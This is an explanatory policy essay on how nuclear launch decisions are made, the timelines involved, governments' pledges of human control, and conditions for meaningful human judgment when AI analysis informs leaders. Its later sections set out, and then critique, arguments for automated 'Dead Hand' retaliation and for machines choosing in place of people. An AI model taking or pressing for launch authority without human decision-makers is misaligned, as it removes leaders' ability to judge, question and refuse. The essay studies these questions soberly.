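# Human judgment in nuclear launch decisions: who should decide, and how AI analysis should be presented to them

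## How a nuclear launch decision is made, minute by minute

A nuclear launch decision is the choice of a national leader, or a small group of leaders, to order the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons, and each needs a way to warn its leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. Specialists call the sensors, people, procedures and links that do this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that the American system consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *NC3* (Hersman, Brewer and Claeys, 2020) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to the American system: warning of an attack and describing it, planning, connecting the people who decide, receiving the president's orders, and directing the forces.

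Military planners now want AI to help with several of these functions, while several nuclear-armed governments have promised that humans will keep control of the decision itself. The practical meaning of that promise depends on who learns what, when they learn it, and what they can still change at that point. The United States is by far the best documented case, and nearly all the public timings are American.

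Under the American rule of sole authority, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. Senior officers advise the president and pass the order on. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither these officers nor Congress can overrule the order.

### Two ways the process can start

*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, borrows a distinction that the political scientist Peter Feaver presented to a Senate committee in 2017. He distinguished situations in which the military wakes up the president from those in which the president wakes up the military.

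Cold War planners designed the American system for a surprise Soviet attack, in which sensors detect missiles in flight and the president must decide before they land. If the president initiates a launch when no attack is under way, the order still goes through a command center, with the same identity check and the same message to the crews, but there is no such deadline. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led US Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces), told Knight-Boyle that the officers on duty would probably use the extra time to ask the president what had happened and whether vital national interests were at stake, and to call senior officials into a conference. Kehler would expect this of experienced officers, but the law does not require the president to consult anyone. It does require officers to refuse an illegal order.

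A president would have more time to decide in a war already in progress. At Congress's request, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) examined the emergencies in which an American president might have to decide quickly. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. They think the most likely such emergency is an enemy's use of a nuclear weapon in a regional war. They expect the president would then feel pressure to respond within hours or days, but with no fixed deadline. Hersman and colleagues, reporting on a workshop at Strategic Command, describe crises that could last weeks or months, much of it in public.

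Chambers and colleagues rate a massive strike on American nuclear forces as the least likely but most dangerous of their emergencies. Every minute matters in such a strike, and engineers originally built NC3 to handle it. A requirement for human judgment that works only in slower crises would not cover the case where judgment is hardest to exercise.

### From the satellite to the president

A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and infrared satellites can detect the plume about one minute after launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives these figures in its minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian attack. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, and later co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. He knew the system well, but his timings are an outsider's estimates.

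The satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. The results go immediately to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian warning organization in Colorado Springs, to Strategic Command near Omaha, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four on Blair's timeline, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must give their commanders a first attack assessment, which is their judgment of whether an attack is under way, where it came from, what it is aimed at, and how confident they are. At this stage the teams choose no, medium or high confidence, and medium is enough to bring in the president. Knight-Boyle adds that supporting intelligence or an existing crisis would make that call more likely.

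The call is an emergency conference, which Kehler describes as escalating in steps. Duty officers first bring in people who can help confirm what is happening, then more senior people, and the president only if the matter still looks serious. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of these steps and connect the president immediately. Accounts differ on how the president would be reached. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that the Pentagon command center contacts the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects the secure line. Blair thought that the head of Strategic Command might telephone the president directly, possibly on a cell phone. Meanwhile, aides would hurry the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a car with communications equipment.

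Who else is on the call matters for any standard of judgment. Blair lists the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US military officer) and about ten others, including the secretaries of defense and state and the national security advisor. He reports that some of them fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join stay silent unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command does most of the talking. At about minute nine, this officer takes roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and to make a recommendation.

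Radar, the second kind of sensor, comes in only then. The United States has five large warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, with a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from, and Blair estimates ten to fifteen. The radars let the military check a warning with two sensors that work on different physical principles, a practice it calls dual phenomenology. Chambers and colleagues write that a signal must pass this test before the staff assess it as a viable threat.

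If both accounts are right, satellite data and a provisional level of confidence are enough for the president to start hearing about ways to retaliate, and the radar result arrives during the deliberation. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure could decide to launch before the radars had provided any data.

### From the president to the missile

Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the emergency conference becomes a decision conference, the formal call in which the president hears the options, chooses one and proves his or her identity. The senior duty officer at the Pentagon command center runs the call. The options are in a briefing book inside the "football," a case that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Published descriptions of the football's contents conflict. Knight-Boyle says it holds secure communications equipment as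 well as the book, while the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes war plans but no communications gear.

The president may also reject every option in the book. Strategic Command can build a new one during a crisis, and lawyers and planners would review it on a shortened schedule. People with planning experience told Knight-Boyle that an option with a few weapons takes relatively little time to build, but a large strike with new objectives could not be planned during a crisis. So if missiles are already in flight, the president must in practice choose a prepared option or wait.

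To authenticate an order, the president reads a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit." The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. Staff at the command center then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that they could send it within one minute of the president's order, while Blair estimates about two minutes.

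Missile crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Five two-officer crews together control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The crews enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

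The crews check that the order is genuine, but not whether it is wise or whether the warning behind it was true. The warning teams, the people on the conference call and the president have to make all the judgments about the attack itself before the order goes out.

### The time budget

The table below shows when these steps would occur during a missile flight of about 30 minutes, the usual figure for a land-based missile from Russia. All timings are estimates from open sources.

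| Minutes after launch | Step | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the plume | Blair; "almost instantaneously" in Knight-Boyle |
| 4 | Warning teams give their first level of confidence | Blair |
| 4–9 | Staff reach the president and available advisers | Blair |
| 9–10 | Head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Blair |
| About 10 | Radars first detect the missiles | Knight-Boyle; 10–15 in Blair |
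| 10–17 | President hears updates and deliberates | Blair; under 10 minutes from notification in Knight-Boyle |
| 17–17.5 | President states a choice and authenticates it | Blair |
| 18–20 | Command center sends the order | Blair; about 1 minute in Knight-Boyle |
| 20–22 | Land-based crews check the order and prepare to fire | Blair; as little as 2 minutes in Knight-Boyle |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Blair |
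| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Blair |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire | Blair; about 15 minutes after the order in Knight-Boyle |

If the first warheads land at minute 27 and the land-based missiles need five minutes to get clear, the first missile has to leave by minute 22. Before that, authentication takes half a minute, sending the order takes two minutes, and the crews need another two, so the president has to decide by about minute 17.5. The briefing ended at minute ten, which leaves seven or eight minutes if every earlier step went to plan.

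Other analysts reach different estimates from much the same facts. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time staff need to establish that the attack is real and the time needed for the launch. In a separate article, Lewis gives 18 to 28 minutes, but that figure subtracts only the launch steps (two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines), so it also includes detection and assessment. Anyone writing requirements should check when a "decision time" figure starts and what has already been subtracted from it. The disagreement also means that nobody outside government can say whether the president would have eight minutes or two.

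The public record is less detailed for missiles launched from a submarine near the American coast. The Congressional Research Service says only that they might arrive in half the time, or about 15 minutes. The next table applies the step lengths from the first table to a 15-minute flight. Its figures are calculated from estimates and assume that the president answers the telephone immediately.

| Minutes after launch | Step | How the figure arises |
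|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume | As for a 30-minute flight |
| 4 | First level of confidence | As for a 30-minute flight |
| 4–5 | President joins at once and hears a one-minute briefing | Best case; reaching the president could take 5 minutes more |
| 5 to about 6 | President deliberates | What remains: between half a minute and a minute and a half |
| 5.5–6.5 | Latest moment to state a choice | Half a minute for authentication, 1–2 minutes for sending |
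| 8–10 | Crews check the order and prepare to fire | 2 minutes |
| 10–15 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | 5 minutes |
| 15 | Warheads land | Half of the 30-minute flight |

If staff needed the full five minutes to find the president, the deadline would pass before the briefing began. The president would have somewhat more time if the silos, which lie far inland, were not among the first targets, or if planners accepted the loss of some missiles on the ground. Without the five-minute allowance for the whole force to get clear, the president would have about six minutes. Ronald Reagan also gave six minutes in his memoirs, in a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, and asked how anyone could apply reason in that time.

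Radar confirmation would also come after the deadline if it took as long as it does for a land-based missile. The coastal radars might see a missile from nearby waters sooner than ten minutes after launch, but these accounts give no figure. Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected for their entire flight, which would leave no time for a decision.

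### Where the deadline comes from

The deadline to respond before the warheads land exists because the United States keeps part of its force in fixed silos, whose positions an attacker knows. No American law or procedure requires a response by then. As Chambers and colleagues explain, bombers can take off and move elsewhere if warning comes early enough, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. A missile in a silo can only be fired or left where it is. Submarines take too long to fire to meet the deadline in either table, but missing it does not put them at greater risk because they are hidden at sea.

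Launch on warning means firing the silo-based missiles in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Launch under attack usually means the same thing, though some sources distinguish the two. Chambers and colleagues avoid both terms and write "employ before destruction," which makes the reason for the hurry clearer.

Waiting is therefore a real choice, a point the study makes repeatedly. A president can always decline to use nuclear weapons, gather more information and order retaliation later from the forces that survive. If only a few silos were under attack, the study finds little reason to rush, since hundreds of other missiles would remain. The pressure to launch quickly becomes strong only if a massive attack looks likely to succeed or the president fears that the command system will fail. A leader who expects to die, or to lose contact with the submarines,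 has a reason to act early regardless of the threat to the silos. The study therefore places funding for resilient communications near the top of its recommendations.

According to the National Security Archive (2019), launch on warning drew sharp criticism in the early 1980s, when hints emerged that it had become part of Pentagon policy, and the end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman force. Blair became the most persistent critic. He argued that the procedure itself pushes a president towards launching, compared the president to a conductor on a runaway train, and warned that a president in that position might hastily order "retaliation" for an attack that was not happening. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina make a similar charge in *The Button*, which Knight-Boyle quotes. Critics also point to the false warnings of the Cold War, arguing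 that a president without the option of a prompt launch would have to wait, and that waiting would expose a false alarm.

Chambers and colleagues defend the option mainly by its effect on an enemy's planning. A Russian general considering an attack on American missiles cannot be sure they will still be in their silos when his warheads arrive, and cannot predict how a president with minutes to act will behave. They also object to the usual remedy, de-alerting, which would physically change the missiles so that firing them takes hours or days. In a crisis, both sides might race to reverse the change, and whichever side was behind would be a tempting target. Crews would also lose skill if they no longer trained for a daily mission. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, since staff recognized every past false warning before it led to a presidential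 decision about launching.

Each side argues its own case better than it answers the other's. If submarines guarantee retaliation, as Chambers and colleagues insist, a prompt launch adds little to what the United States could do after an attack. Its value then lies almost entirely in what an enemy believes beforehand, which nobody can measure. The critics can cite false alarms but no case in which one came close to producing an American launch order. They fear a convincing error during a real crisis, which has not occurred. The risk of an attack that the option of prompt launch would have deterred and the risk of a mistaken launch are both small and unknown, so the choice depends on which risk one finds more worrying. It matters that the study went to the Pentagon's policy office and that Blair was a campaigner, but neither fact settles the question.

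As long as the option exists, someone has to make it usable, which requires a procedure that lets people reach a decision in a few minutes. Chambers and colleagues want the same procedure to support a president who decides to wait, and not to pressure the president towards any decision.

### Who can give the order in other states

Much less is public about launch procedures outside the United States, and parts of this account rely on outside analysts' reconstructions. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister alone authorizes nuclear use and leaves sealed instructions aboard the submarines in case an attack destroys the government. In France, the president alone decides. Neither country has land-based missiles, so neither has to decide before incoming warheads reach its silos. Russia's president has the formal authority, but the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff have their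 own communications briefcases, and analysts disagree on whether one of them must take part in an order. China publishes no procedure. Authority appears to rest with the top Communist Party leadership and to pass through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. India assigns the decision to a political council under the prime minister, advised by a second council of officials and officers. In Pakistan, ministers and military chiefs sit on a National Command Authority under the prime minister, although many observers think the army effectively decides. A promise that "humans" will decide can therefore refer to one elected person, a committee, or a group whose membership outsiders have to guess.

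### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually express that promise as "human in the loop." A human is in the loop when a system cannot take a given action until a human approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no one is in a position to approve or stop the action.

These labels describe single actions, so one chain can contain all three. Suppose software removes radar tracks it classifies as birds or debris before an analyst sees them. The analyst is out of the loop for that removal, or on the loop if the software displays what it discarded and lets the analyst correct mistakes. The president is still in the loop for the launch, but would be deciding from data that software had already filtered.

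American officers use the phrase "human in the loop" for different people. At a symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara of the Air Force meant the president, who will always decide whether to use the weapon. On the same panel, Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman meant someone who makes sure the data being transmitted are right. Others, in TWZ's summary, spoke of humans being in "or at least on" the loop, as if the difference were slight. It is large when a warhead is fifteen minutes away, because a human in the loop approves an action in advance, while a human on the loop has to notice in time that it should stop.

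### What is public about AI in the chain

Early-warning systems already use semi-automated equipment to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

One use of AI is processing sensor data. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The aim was to reduce false tracks. Agahi also describes ideas for comparing a plume's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and for detecting sensors that have begun to malfunction. The second idea is attractive because technical faults have caused several false alarms.

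Another is data fusion, which means combining information from many sources into one picture. In September 2026 the press reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, planned software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neuman told the 2025 symposium that he wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for sending an order to the forces. He thought a human operator could not do this when signals travel in a hundred directions and an enemy may have compromised some of them.

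Strategic Command has promoted planning aids more openly than any other use of AI. Gen. Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools." A month later he said that if a president asked for something new, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He ruled out letting a machine make the decision. Decision-support tools of this kind gather information, interpret it or recommend actions, and leave the decision to a human. One such project predates the current interest in AI. Chambers and colleagues report that in early 2018 the Pentagon approved the requirements for a visual display for the president and senior advisers, with the Air Force leading the work. At the time of their study, staff would have conveyed the situation by voice or video call.

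It is hard to establish how much of this is in service. In January 2025, Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported that nuclear command and control had so far remained off-limits to the military's AI experiments. Public statements since then have mostly been about development, plans and hopes. They suggest that AI is approaching the chain from its edges, through sensors and planning staffs, but they do not show that any AI product is used in attack assessment today.

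Secrecy limits how much detail any public account can add. Chambers and colleagues put part of their study in a classified annex and say that an open paper cannot cover some technical and operational details. The president's guidance for nuclear planning is also classified. As far as the public record shows, the government has not disclosed the error rates of its warning software, what that software discards before an analyst looks, or whether anyone would mention a machine's estimate on the president's call. Outsiders would need these facts to judge a promise to keep a "human in the loop."

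### Would faster processing give the president more time?

In a debate covered by Breaking Defense, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, argued that AI would leave more time for the decision. A missile takes half an hour at most to arrive, she reasoned, so time spent working out what is happening is lost to the decision, and computers can recognize patterns and predict flight paths quickly. Her opponent Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, doubted that the software would work in the one situation that matters, because there is no data from a nuclear war to train it on.

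Even if Scharre is wrong and the software works perfectly, instant assessment would save at most three minutes, because satellites detect the launch at minute one and the teams report at minute four, as the first table shows. Some of that time would be lost anyway, since a missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes and nobody can predict its target well until they stop. The next five minutes go to finding the president and getting advisers on the line, which depends on telephones and people. Radar confirmation has to wait until the missiles come within range. Chambers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sensors: in a large attack, even perfect detection would provide only "additional seconds or minutes," because the flight time sets the limit.

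Cotton's time saving is larger, cutting planning from hours to minutes, but it would help most in a regional war that lasts for days, where time is less short to begin with. When missiles are half an hour away, the president either picks from prepared options or waits.

If software saves a minute, the president may not get it unless the launch procedure says so. Staff could use it to check the warning again or to wait for the secretary of defense to join the call, and either might be a better use. Planners could also start expecting a faster answer.

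Three extra minutes would matter most in the submarine case, where they would lengthen the decision window from about one minute to about four. During that time the president would have the satellite evidence, perhaps in a much clearer form, but quite possibly still no radar data. Chambers and colleagues would rather gain time before the launch, through better intelligence on whether an adversary is preparing its nuclear forces, so that advisers have already met and discussed the possibilities by the time a satellite detects anything. Data-fusion software could help there too, and analysts would have hours or days to question its findings.

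## How much human judgment to require

Faster software could save the president a few minutes or improve the information the president acts on, but neither would determine how much judgment a person must still exercise. Governments have addressed that question mostly in single sentences, and they have made different commitments.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to some form of human control. The table quotes their statements from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026), which has none from Israel or North Korea. Several of the statements come from review conferences of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), where member states periodically assess how the treaty is working.

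| Statement | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|
| UK defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control by political leaders; no mention of warning or analysis |
| US, UK and France, joint NPT paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning and analysis, and carrying out the order |
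| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | The same stages, for a president's decision to start or stop nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order the president has already given |
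| Pakistan, reply to a 2024 UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, with an undefined standard of quality |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Responsibility, plus human control of weapons systems |
| India, Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, of no specified kind |
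| US national report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning, analysis and execution, in looser terms than in 2022 |
| Russia, national report to the NPT conference, 2026 (machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, with no stage named |

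The word "informing" matters most, because a promise that covers only the decision leaves the attack assessment unprotected. Section 1638 also leaves it unprotected, although it is strict about execution. A "positive" action is one that somebody has to take, so a crew that watched an automatic launch without stopping it would not satisfy the principle.

The American wording has become looser. In 2022 it covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 version drops those words, so a single officer somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The Trump administration may simply have shortened the sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon's policy chief has ruled out an update, so a new review is unlikely to provide fuller wording.

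Some of these commitments have less to do with AI than their reputation suggests. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the 2022 joint paper does not mention AI. He also found that an early draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI included the sentence about "informing and executing," but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The sentence reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

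The scope of "informing" matters more now than it did in 2022. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a July 2026 speech, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quoted the current head of US Strategic Command as saying that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission and help interpret vast streams of data. Ten months earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Both statements could be true, because Strategic Command does a lot of analysis outside those systems. Shanahan worries that such analysis will influence a nuclear decision without anyone noticing.

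### Attempts to agree on more

The UN General Assembly's nonbinding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is broader than most of the national statements. The Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems themselves. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

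The vote in December 2025 was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear weapon state voted in favor.

Britain, France and the United States opposed a demand close to their own promise of 2022. The American delegation also objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general, calling it a step towards a global regime with centralized control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on nuclear systems as reflecting the same outlook. If that is right, Washington was objecting to the UN General Assembly setting the rule rather than to human control.

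By July 2026, talks had added little. The Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle. That year's NPT conference ended without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that UN members met in Geneva in June for an informal exchange on military AI, the first under UN auspices.

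The General Assembly had put AI in nuclear command systems on its provisional agenda for the autumn. On October 19 an Indian delegate told a UN disarmament meeting that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The statement was no more specific than what India had said in February.

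### Ninety seconds to approve

Suppose satellites report missiles rising from an adversary's territory. Software combines the satellite data with intelligence reports, writes an assessment that gives high confidence of an attack, and recommends one of the prepared responses. An officer reads the assessment aloud on the conference call. Ninety seconds later the leader approves the recommendation, and crews carry out the order. Ninety seconds is about the longest an American president could deliberate if a submarine attacked from near the coast.

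This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, because a human made the decision. It would also satisfy the Indian and British wordings, and the Chinese one as long as the leader accepts responsibility and people control the weapons. It is consistent with Section 1638 too, since people authenticate the order and turn the keys. Whether it satisfies Russia's wording depends on whether ninety seconds of listening counts as "judgment," which Russia's report does not define.

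The 2022 American and joint wordings are harder to apply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security policy, imagines a fully automated chain from sensor data to a confident recommendation to the leader. He thinks this would technically keep a human in the loop, which he finds "hardly reassuring." On a literal reading he may be too generous, because the chain has no human in the actions that inform the decision. But the government could fix this by having an officer read out the text or click "forward," because the wordings require a human to be present without specifying what the human must do.

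Only Pakistan's phrase, "meaningful human control," clearly aims to exclude the case, and Pakistan does not define it. In December 2024, Russia opposed putting that phrase and several similar terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some force, since two governments could use the phrase to mean entirely different procedures. But that is a reason to write down what the phrase requires, and Russia also opposed "forms and degree of human involvement," which would at least have begun to do so.

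Something like the ninety-second approval may already have happened with conventional weapons. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, quote a user of Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. He spent about twenty seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human." Each target had to wait for his approval, so he was still in the loop.

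### Five conditions for meaningful judgment

A workable definition of meaningful human judgment is a decision by someone who has the authority, information, time and understanding to make it, and who is really free to choose otherwise. Each requirement rules out a different way the ninety-second approval could go wrong.

A requirement for human judgment should name both the person who decides whether to use nuclear weapons and the person who may reject the software's assessment. If staff cannot reach the leader, a duty officer whom the country has not entrusted with the decision may give the approval instead. Earlier in the chain, if the officer who reads out the assessment has no power to hold it back or call it doubtful, nobody has judged the warning.

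In the ninety-second case, the right leader hears only what the software produced. Lin objects to the automated chain mainly because it leaves the leader nothing else on which to base a decision. He illustrates the danger with an American false alarm of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer. A realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that combined every sensor feed would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Someone had to look outside the data to recognize the false alarm. The leader needs at least one source that has not passed through the same software, and needs to know which parts of the briefing a machine wrote.

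A leader can hear a one-minute briefing and approve a launch within ninety seconds, but asking a question, hearing the answer and thinking again would take longer. No single minimum time suits every crisis, but a requirement can specify when the clock starts (after the briefing, not at detection) and what the leader must have time to do. At a minimum, the leader needs time to put one question to someone able to check the answer. If a state cannot provide that time during a 15-minute attack, it has to either give up launching before impact in that case or admit that the decision would fall below its standard.

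Slower decisions may become more important. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited options. These are relevant mainly in the slower regional crises, where rules could require much more than one question.

A leader who hears "high confidence" may not know whether it refers to the sensor reading, the identity of the attacker or the wisdom of the recommended response. But no leader could meet a requirement to understand how the software works. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, from which even specialists generally cannot extract rules that people can understand. Its output can show that certain signals tend to go together, but not why. The leader can still know what the sensors observed, what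 the software inferred, what might make the inference wrong, and what the proposed strike would do. One practical way to check the leader's understanding is to ask what evidence would change the decision.

Even a well-informed leader might be shown only one option, next to a countdown, with no staff prepared for a refusal. The leader could then approve with one word but would have to argue for a refusal. For the leader to have a real choice, the options have to include waiting, and staff have to be as ready to carry that out as to launch. The leader's silence should not trigger a launch.

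These conditions add detail to the first of Lin's five principles, that humans remain the most important element in nuclear command. He prefers "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "in the loop" because they draw attention to what people are supposed to do. His second principle is that nobody can assess AI apart from a country's nuclear posture. This applies directly to decision time, because the silo missiles create the deadline. His third is that states are very unlikely to agree on limits to military AI, since even an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. His fourth therefore concerns limits that a country imposes on itself. He lists time for human review and clear criteria for evaluating the result among the signs of a lower-risk use.

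Lin's fifth principle is that AI could sometimes strengthen human control, for example over access to the weapons. He also writes that people who have no real fear of nuclear war are probably not the best people to decide on it. The five conditions do not supply that fear, and no procedure can give a leader wisdom or mercy, though it can provide time and information.

Shanahan warns about people further from the decision. He thinks a ban on automated launch is relatively easy to write, and that preventing false confidence in the information reaching leaders is harder. An error in one model could spread through connected systems. An intelligence analyst could use a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) for a task unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the result could end up in a nuclear assessment with no label showing that it came from AI. He wants staff to disclose explicitly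 whenever they use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants these hidden influences studied before a crisis, because there may be no time to ask about them during one.

If he is right, applying the five conditions to the leader alone would not be enough. A president who hears three sources agree cannot tell whether they all relied on the same model. Someone earlier in the process, with hours or days to work, has to meet the conditions on the president's behalf.

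### The case for automatic retaliation

Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, but at least one published argument comes close. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the defense scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the reasoning in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less and less time to respond, so an enemy might believe it could destroy the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation. If retaliation were automatic, the enemy would have no reason to try.

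The title refers to Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a real system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, this was taken to mean that the leaders were dead, and the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

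Perimeter was thus only partly automatic, because a person still made the final decision. It also required an explosion, so a false missile warning could not set it off. One advantage was that a leader who trusted it would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died.

The official in the bunker would still have met few of the five conditions. He would have had authority, because a machine had just transferred it to him, but he might have had no information beyond the machine's inference. An accidental explosion that also cut the communications link might have produced the same sensor readings as an attack that killed the government's leaders.

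Lowther and McGiffin's argument supports assured retaliation better than it supports automation. Hidden submarines and sturdier communications also help assure retaliation, and they leave a person in charge. An automated response to a warning would still depend on the warning sensors, so if they miss a stealthy missile, the computer will too.

Schwartz and Horowitz collect further objections, including Scharre's point that training data is lacking. Soviet officials used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They fed it mostly data that confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and a similar failure in a nuclear system could destroy a city, which would not recover as the market did.

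An enemy could also break into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups able to exploit such a weakness went on to launch a nuclear attack. An enemy could therefore be tempted to disable a system designed to deter a first strike, and then strike first.

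### Could a machine choose more humanely?

Hill and Gerras doubt that people working with AI will outperform AI alone in fast, intense warfare. In their account, decisions arrive faster than people can consider them, and a backlog forms. People then start approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the software, or changing its settings without permission. They remain officially in control, but the machine is in effect deciding. Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only for decision support.

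In research on hiring by Shane Schweitzer and others, participants judged job applicants to be less human, for example less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when told that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected them. If that effect carries over to war, a human decision made with a machine's help could be less humane than one made without it.

The article is about battlefield targeting, and only its editorial introduction mentions nuclear weapons. The difference matters because the argument centers on a backlog of targets. One Lavender user spoke of 36,000 waiting, whereas a national leader faces one decision or a few. The danger of excessive deference still applies to nuclear decisions, but better briefings and more time would also reduce it.

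The comparison is uneven because Hill and Gerras give the machine a humane objective and the person a decision-support system without one. Such a system could show its user the expected deaths from each option. Someone also has to write the machine's objective in advance. If the machine counted every life equally, it might never retaliate, and an enemy who learned this would have less to fear. If it gave priority to its own country's citizens, it might recommend striking first. An engineer or official would therefore have made the moral choice years earlier, without knowing the circumstances.

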